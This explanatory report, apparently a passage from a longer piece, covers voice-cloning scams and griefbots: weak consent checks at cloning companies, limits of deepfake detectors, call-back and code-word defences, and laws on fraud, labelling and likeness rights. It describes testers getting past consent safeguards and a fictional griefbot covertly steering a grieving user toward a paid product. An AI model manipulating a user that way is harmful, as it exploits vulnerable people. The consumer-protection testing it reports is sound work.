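A voice-cloning company can prevent a fake by confirming that the voice's owner has agreed. In a strict check, the customer reads an unpredictable sentence aloud, and software checks whether the words match the sentence and whether the speaker's voice matches the one to be cloned.

Few companies were this strict in March 2025, when Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reviewed six of them. The reviewers tried to clone a colleague's voice from public recordings. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a Senate subcommittee that they succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only had users tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI asked for a spoken phrase first. But NBC Miami reports that the reviewers also got past Resemble AI's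 check easily, so only Descript's was even somewhat effective. Descript was also among the four companies that required only a name or an email address to open an account, so it would have known little about a customer who did manage to clone a stranger's voice.

How much a service checks its customers can also depend on what they pay. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* tested cloning services in 2024, using the $5 version of ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs said that it verified voices in its professional version, which cost $99 a month.

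Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition that followed the 2025 review, but the organisation doesn't appear to have repeated the test. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED, in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked ElevenLabs, among other things, how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it caught only after the clone existed. Such figures would be far better evidence than a list of policies. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs replied that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses both software and people to look for violations. Blocking celebrity clones doesn't protect private individuals such as Sharon Brightwell's daughter.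 The other three companies did not immediately respond.

The most detailed later test covers one company, Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026) reports that the service now displayed a script for the customer to read but didn't check that the recording matched it. The testers also had synthetic and cloned voices deliver messages taken from known scams, and no filter stopped them. The complaint presents only the advocacy group's side, though Speechify could easily disprove the claim about the script if it were false.

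Brookman recommends stricter measures, including payment details that link each customer to the audio, filters for phrases common in fraud, and a public tool from each company that recognises the company's own output. The filters could block legitimate uses, such as a novelist's audiobook in which a character says she has crashed the car and needs money.

A strict consent check, which requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud, would also affect the bereaved. They could clone a dead relative's voice only if the relative had recorded consent while alive or the company made an exception. Otherwise, they would have to use a laxer service or open-source software.

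### Automatic detectors

A detector works without the cooperation of whoever made the voice. Developers train it on recordings labelled real or synthetic. It then scores each new recording and flags any that score above a chosen threshold.

Software does much better than people on a broad collection of clips. The detector in Müller and Choong's 2026 game was right 94.5% of the time, more than 20 percentage points better than the players. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 84%, on two newer types of generator, including those built like language models.

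Accuracy can fall much further on unfamiliar material. A detector in *AUDDT* (2025) scored above 90% on several standard test sets but close to chance on speech recorded outside the studio. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), a large existing detector caught an average of 86% of clips from commercial services, but only 40% from one of them. A smaller detector with better-chosen training data caught 87% from that service. This test used only synthetic clips, so it didn't measure how often either detector would mistake real speech for fake.

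Mistaking real speech for fake may be the bigger problem. The detector in *AUDDT* also labelled as fake 82% of real recordings that other software had enhanced. It had apparently learned to recognise traces of neural processing, which phones and meeting apps increasingly apply to real speech. This kind of processing can erase the watermark from a cloned voice, and it can also cause a detector to flag a daughter's real voice as fake.

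*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) gives two reasons for such failures. No training set can cover every new generator, codec and microphone, and real and synthetic speech overlap more as generators improve. New training data can solve the first problem for a while, but it can't help detectors separate voices that no longer differ. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) adds that the usual benchmarks lack the latest generators, and that researchers have paid little attention to emotional speech and streaming audio. A live scam call in a daughter's cloned, sobbing voice could involve all three, so published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well detectors would work on such a call.

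### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, because calls with cloned voices are rare. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice (nobody knows the real rate), and that a detector catches 95% of these calls and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. In a million calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 cloned voices and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 real calls.

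share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Someone who gets ten calls a day would get a false alarm about every ten days and a call from a cloned voice about once every 2.7 years. By then, they would have dismissed roughly 100 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 10,500, while still catching 95% of clones.

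A cheaper solution is to check only the calls that include a request for money. If 2,000 of the million calls do, and these contain 90 of the 100 clones, then clones make up 4.5% of the calls checked instead of 0.01%, and the same detector becomes useful. The table also shows a weaker detector, whose performance may be closer to what detectors achieve outside the laboratory.

| Calls checked | Clones caught / real calls flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
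|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 95% / 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The 2,000 that ask for money | 95% / 1% | 86 | 19 | 82% |
| All 1,000,000 | 80% / 10% | 80 | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| The 2,000 that ask for money | 80% / 10% | 72 | 191 | 27% |

This approach doesn't check the ten clones that don't ask for money. The impostors who posed as senior US officials sometimes wanted only an introduction or an authentication code. The approach also requires software that follows what people say on the phone, which many will consider intrusive. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that Google had previewed for Android. The phone itself screens a call for known scam patterns and displays a warning such as "Banks will never ask you to move your money to keep it safe".

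Software that detects a caller asking for $15,000 in cash and telling the listener to keep it secret from the bank can reasonably issue a warning, whoever is speaking. This approach would also catch human impersonators, whom a synthetic-speech detector would correctly classify as human. It would not flag people merely because they lost their voice to illness and call their families using a clone of it. Checking the voice is most useful when the request could be innocent, such as when a caller says she is the listener's daughter and has lost her wallet.

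### Telephone number authentication

American phone companies check callers' numbers with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company signs a statement about the caller's right to use the number, and the recipient's phone company verifies the signature. The recipient's screen may then show that the number is verified or display a label such as "Scam Likely".

Verifying the caller's number could help if a scammer fakes the daughter's own number, which may have happened to Brightwell. It does little against a stranger calling from a number he is entitled to use, because the system doesn't check the caller's intentions. Sharevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which a green "Verified Number" badge helped people decide to trust the number but didn't help them recognise a scam. The badge might make a scam from a valid number more convincing. Scammers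 also find ways around the system, and phone companies often label calls incorrectly.

Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken warnings by phoning 36 blind and 36 sighted people with a recorded scam about interest rates or Social Security numbers. Some heard no warning, some a short one, and some a longer one that explained the scam. Only two people pressed 1 as the recording asked, and the researchers conclude that the warnings work. But both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1, so the test can't show whether the warnings protect anyone.

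It also used no familiar voice, and a familiar voice may be what makes people ignore a warning. In one account Brookman quotes, a grandparent in New York went to the bank for $5,000 after a call about a car accident. The teller warned of fraud, but the grandparent felt certain the voice was the grandson's and didn't believe her.

### Code words and calling back

Asking for a family code word checks whether the caller knows a secret, however convincing the voice is. Kimberly Hyun, the marketing researcher, recommends one in Arshad's article. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* also suggested code words after their scam calls but did not test them. No published experiment seems to examine whether frightened people remember to ask for a code word, or what they do when the caller can't supply it.

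Families may not ask for the code word during a call. If a supposed daughter sobs for ten seconds and then hands the phone to a supposed lawyer, her mother has no time to ask. Del Mastro's caller ordered her not to speak. If the mother does ask, the caller may say that her daughter is too upset to remember, which is believable because a real daughter could forget the code word after an accident. A family that treats a missing code word as proof of fraud would then fail to help her.

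Families sometimes have something like a code word without having planned it. A grandmother quoted by Brookman heard a voice exactly like her grandson's say "Hi Gramma" and knew at once that it wasn't him, because he calls her Gramma Beth. A relative doesn't need the presence of mind to ask for a pet name, as they would for a code word, but a scammer could find the name in a birthday message online.

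Researchers could test code words without frightening anyone. They would ask half of a group of relatives to agree on a word, then some weeks later send everyone a hurried but harmless request in a cloned voice. The share who asked for the word would probably be an upper limit on the share who would ask in a real emergency, when people have much less attention to spare.

Contacting the relative directly has better support, though only from individual cases such as Brightwell's and Del Mastro's. A call-back works equally well against an actor and a voice clone, and the family doesn't need to prepare for it. A scammer can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but when a mother dials her daughter's saved number, the network normally connects her to her daughter's phone. The call-back fails if the daughter doesn't answer, and scammers prepare for this by saying that the police have taken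 her phone.

The harder obstacle is a caller who threatens anyone who checks. One mother in Brookman's testimony got around this by opening a location-sharing app. She had heard her daughter crying hysterically before an "officer" took over and told her to come immediately. The app showed that her daughter was at home, and the man on the line couldn't know she had looked. The app shows only where a phone is, and many adult children won't want to share their location with their parents all the time, but it lets a frightened parent check without having to defy the caller.

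## Laws and rules on copying the living and the dead

Most of the law that applies to AI impersonation is older than the technology. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the criminal uses a cloned voice. Newer laws mostly require labels on generated content or give people ownership of their voice and face, and both kinds protect the living better than the dead.

### Fraud and automated calls

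In the United States, a caller who obtains money by lying over the phone generally commits wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), in force since 1 April 2024, also prohibits posing as a government body or a business, or as one of their officials or agents. The FTC could already sue over deceptive practices, but a 2021 Supreme Court ruling had made it much harder to recover victims' money. Under the new rule, the FTC can ask a court for both refunds and fines.

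The FTC's impersonation rule doesn't cover a caller who poses as a grandchild. In a family-emergency scam, it could apply to a caller posing as a police officer but not to one posing as the relative, whose voice is the most likely to be cloned. On the day it published the rule, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals and widening who could be liable. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* lists a January 2025 hearing as the latest step, and the agency doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal.

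The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled on 8 February 2024 that AI voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if the caller follows the existing restrictions, although the FCC (2024) announced that it had made them illegal. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024), a telemarketer needs prior written consent, even if a live agent controls the artificial voice. The person called can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law deliberately.

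The best-known enforcement case shows the limits of these rules. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for displaying a false caller ID number, not for cloning a voice. A jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges that included impersonating a candidate. The authorities could at least identify Kramer, which they often can't do with a scammer who calls from abroad.

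### Who bears the loss

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into making a bank transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator's rules cover up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable and could not protect themselves from the scam.

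Suppose a woman in Britain transfers £2,000 because she hears her daughter's voice asking for it. If her bank deducts the full £100, she gets £1,900 back, and each bank pays £950. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Critics of compulsory refunds argue that customers may take less care if they expect their money back. The rules include the deduction and the negligence exception to address this concern.

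Whether an American bank must refund a scam victim depends largely on who sends the money. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, a customer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer usually loses no more than $50. If a caller uses a cloned voice to trick a mother into reading out her bank's security code and then moves $5,000 himself, the transfer is generally unauthorised and the bank has to refund it. If he persuades her to send the money herself, she has authorised the payment and usually bears the loss, though some banks refund such customers voluntarily.

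### Labels on generated content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* explains that companies whose software generates content must put a machine-readable mark on that content, and that anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. Article 50 also requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

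The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act but made only a small change to the marking requirement. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has published guidelines and that companies can follow a voluntary code on marking.

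The duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A son who makes a video of his late father for a family gathering therefore doesn't have to label it, but a political party that used a similar video in an advertisement would. Satire and other clearly creative work still needs a label, but the label can take a form that doesn't spoil the work.

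China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Generated speech must include an audible notice, generated video must include a visible one, and the file must also contain hidden information about its origin. Platforms must check for this information and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. A user can ask a service for a file without the visible or audible notice, but the service must keep a record and the user becomes responsible for labelling the file.

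Labels can't do much about scam calls, because someone willing to commit fraud won't hesitate to leave one out. They matter more for companies and campaigns that want to operate legally. Even then, a label may not reveal who wrote the words, as with the Pelkey video.

### Ownership of a voice or face

Other laws give people control over copies of themselves. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, added voices to the state's protection of names and likenesses, and explicitly covers simulated voices. It applies to everyone, not just singers. A person can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy of their voice, or who supplies a tool whose primary purpose is to make such copies. A general voice-cloning service would probably not be liable under the second rule, because customers also use it for audiobooks and other authorised recordings.

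The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. The version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in June, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic computer-made representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. Each person would own the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. While alive, they could license this right for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement that describes the intended uses. Someone would generally be liable only if they made a replica public and knew that it was unauthorised. Online platforms would have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

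The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. But Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it there on 30 September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

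Cyprus passed a deepfake law before Denmark, whose proposal has attracted more attention than any other European bill of this kind. The Cypriot law of March 2026 bans publishing a deepfake of anyone's physical characteristics, including their voice, without express consent, according to Wolters Kluwer's article. The person imitated can sue for damages, and offenders face criminal penalties.

Denmark's government introduced its deepfake bill on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, has had a picture of her turned into a video without her consent. She hopes the law will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had expected an earlier start,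 in July. The 2025 draft, as translated in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), would require consent before anyone publishes a realistic imitation of a person's physical characteristics.

All these laws and bills protect voices and faces, but not writing style. A chatbot given a man's messages could imitate his style and pet names, and his likeness rights would probably not apply if it only produced text.

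### What survives a person's death

In Britain and the United States, defamation law protects a person's reputation only while they are alive. Relatives can't sue over a lie about a dead person unless it also defames them. Most claims for invasion of privacy end at death too. In both cases, the law treats the injury as personal to someone who can no longer suffer it. The EU's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead either, though member states can add their own rules. Courts would also have difficulty deciding whether a dead person had been defamed, because the person who knows best whether the statement is true can't testify.

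American states that protect dead people's likenesses mostly treat a likeness as property, because property can pass to heirs. California protects people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because of their death. Since January 2025 it has also required the heirs' consent for many digital replicas in films and sound recordings. New York protects performers, and other people whose identity had commercial value, if they lived in the state when they died. A retired bus driver's identity usually has no commercial value, so his children have no claim to his voice in these states.

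| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force | Everyone | 10 years, longer with continued commercial use |
| California | In force | People with a commercially valuable identity | 70 years |
| New York | In force | Performers and others with a commercially valuable identity | 40 years |
| NO FAKES Act | Bill | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
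| Cyprus | Law | Everyone | 50 years |
| Denmark | Bill | Everyone | 50 years (2025 draft) |

The NO FAKES Act would help ordinary families, but often only for the first ten years. To extend that term, heirs would have to show that they had used the likeness publicly, or authorised someone else to, within the previous two years. Each extension lasts five years, so reaching the 70-year limit would take 12 renewals. A film star's estate could qualify easily, because having an old film on sale counts as use. The bus driver's children would have to start using their father's likeness publicly, or let someone else do so, to keep the right to stop others from using it.

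Property rights also protect the heirs' wishes, which may differ from the dead person's. Wolters Kluwer's article warns that an estate could license a dead celebrity's image in ways the celebrity never authorised. Ordinary families could do the same. If Pelkey's sister owned the rights to his likeness, she could authorise a copy that forgave his killer or one that demanded the maximum sentence.

Chinese law gives relatives broader rights. The Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to that person's name, image, reputation or privacy without proving commercial value.

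### Rules for simulated relatives

No American or European law appears to deal specifically with griefbots, though some laws on AI companions may cover them. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at least every three hours during continuing use, that they are not talking to a human. A griefbot that remembers earlier conversations and asks about its user's feelings would probably count as a companion. Users of griefbots already know they are talking to software, so the suicide rule is probably more useful to them than the reminders.

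China has gone further. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures for AI that simulates a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The measures require safety assessments and steps to prevent addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly users. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* reports that an earlier proposal would have banned services that simulate "elderly relatives or personal relationships". The ban appeared among the protections for elderly users, so it probably referred to simulating an elderly user's own relatives. If the final measures include the ban, a company could not offer an 80-year-old widow a simulation of her husband, even if she asked for one.

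Separate draft rules in China cover "digital humans", such as talking avatars. Roya News' *China moves to tighten controls as “digital deceased avatars” industry surges* links the draft to a rise in controversial uses, including copies of the dead, and reports that it would require disclosure and ban replicas made without consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* reports that it would also ban providing virtual relatives, apparently to minors. This would rule out a service like Paren't, the fictional simulation of a dead mother for her eight-year-old son. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, and the regulator doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

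### A cloned grandchild asks for bail money

Suppose a grandmother in Ohio answers the phone and hears an artificial copy of her grandson's voice, crying that he is in jail. A second caller, claiming to be a police officer, takes over, and she hands $9,000 in cash to a courier. Prosecutors can charge both callers with fraud, and the courier too if he knew what he was collecting. The FTC can use its impersonation rule because one caller posed as a police officer. The grandmother can sue for the stolen money and for the illegal use of an artificial voice. But someone has to find the callers first, and the courier may know nothing about them.

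Her bank owes her nothing, because she withdrew the cash herself. British law wouldn't help with this payment either, since compulsory refunds cover only transfers between UK accounts. Sharon Brightwell paid in cash and Deborah Del Mastro wired money to Mexico, so neither would have qualified for a refund in Britain.

The company whose software cloned the voice is easier to find than the caller, but the grandmother would struggle to hold it liable because its product has many legal uses. The grandson has little chance of suing successfully over the use of his voice, since likeness laws mostly cover advertising and publication rather than private calls. The most important gap is therefore that, although the call is already illegal, no one the grandmother can reach has to repay the money.

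### A griefbot recommends a product

The fictional Bianca, whose simulated grandmother advised her to order carbonara from a delivery company, would have a stronger case. EU consumer law requires companies to make clear when they are advertising. It also restricts aggressive selling, and courts consider whether a company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, which could include a recent death. Consumer authorities could act against the griefbot company and perhaps the advertiser, and Bianca could seek compensation or cancel her contract. In the United States, the FTC could treat a hidden paid recommendation as deceptive.

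The grandmother's heirs might also have a claim. In Tennessee, they could sue if someone used her voice in advertising within ten years of her death without their consent. In California, they probably couldn't, because her voice had no commercial value when she died.

These rules work best against paid advertisements. If the model recommends a brand of pasta only because the brand often appears in its training data, nobody has paid for an advertisement. A question such as "Who's your favourite athlete these days?" isn't an advertisement either, although the company could sell the answer. European data protection law would give Bianca some control over her answer because she is alive and the information is about her. But the company could still get her consent through a long sign-up form, when she mainly wants to hear her grandmother's voice.

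### A dead voter appears in a campaign film

A candidate's campaign could make a film in which a factory worker who died last year praises the candidate's jobs plan, even if his daughter never gave permission and believes he would have voted for someone else. She couldn't sue for defamation on his behalf. California's law on dead people's likenesses wouldn't help her, both because her father's identity had no commercial value and because the law exempts political campaigns. American state laws on election deepfakes mostly cover copies of candidates, and federal election law prohibits certain false claims to speak for another candidate or party, but not for a voter.

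The NO FAKES Act would give the daughter a better chance if she had inherited her father's rights. The campaign might argue that the film was biographical or a comment on public affairs. But an invented endorsement is hard to call biography, and the bill's biographical exception doesn't cover a replica that falsely seems to be an authentic recording. A "made with AI" label was no defence under the version of the bill introduced in May, but it might still help the campaign show that its film fell within an exception, because viewers would be less likely to think the recording was authentic.

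In Cyprus, the campaign would need express consent, and the film isn't satire, so the daughter's position looks stronger. But the worker can no longer consent, and the law is unclear on whether his heirs can consent for him. Elsewhere in the EU, the campaign would probably have to label the film as AI-generated. It could dispute even that, because the AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons" and falsely appears authentic. The campaign could argue that a dead man isn't an existing person, or that viewers who know he is dead can't mistake the film for a real recording. The second argument is weaker for an unknown factory worker than for Suharto, because few viewers would know he had died.

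### Free speech, satire and mourning

Copying a politician's voice is an old form of satire, and a law requiring the politician's consent would end it. The NO FAKES Act therefore exempts news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as documentary and biographical works that don't pass for authentic recordings. The Danish draft and the Cypriot law also exempt satire and political criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests. Wolters Kluwer's article argues that this condition makes the exemption uncertain, because a satirical deepfake is usually untrue and the untruth may be what makes it funny. It recommends removing the exemption only for imitations that are materially misleading and create a concrete, serious risk.

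In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that banned many deceptive deepfakes close to elections, because it violated free speech. California had passed the law after Christopher Kohls published a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed parody only with a label in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. The factory worker's daughter would face a similar obstacle, because American courts protect political speech especially strongly.

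Removal procedures can also suppress legal satire. Under the NO FAKES Act as introduced, a platform that received a complaint would have to remove the video to be sure of avoiding liability. If the person who posted it objected, the platform could restore it, but only after at least 14 days. A parody removed ten days before an election would therefore stay down until after the vote. The bill's penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly making a false complaint should deter some abuse. But the person objecting would have to provide a notarised signature and contact details, including an address and telephone number, and an anonymous satirist might give up instead.

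Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar cited in Wolters Kluwer's article, objects for a different reason. He argues that intellectual property exists to create markets, so using it against deepfakes turns them into "a new licensing opportunity" instead of treating them as wrong. This is a particular problem for the dead, whose heirs may need the money. The law could partly address this by letting people forbid certain uses in their wills and requiring whoever inherits the rights to respect those limits.

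Families could also object that the law should not regulate how they mourn. Few people have signed a form about being simulated after death, so strictly requiring the dead person's own consent would prevent most griefbots, including those that users find comforting. The NO FAKES Act, the Danish draft and the Cypriot law mostly avoid this problem by covering only copies that someone makes public. A widower could talk to a simulation of his wife at home without anyone's permission. If he posted a video of it on a public memorial page, he might need permission from whoever inherited her rights, possibly her children from an earlier marriage.
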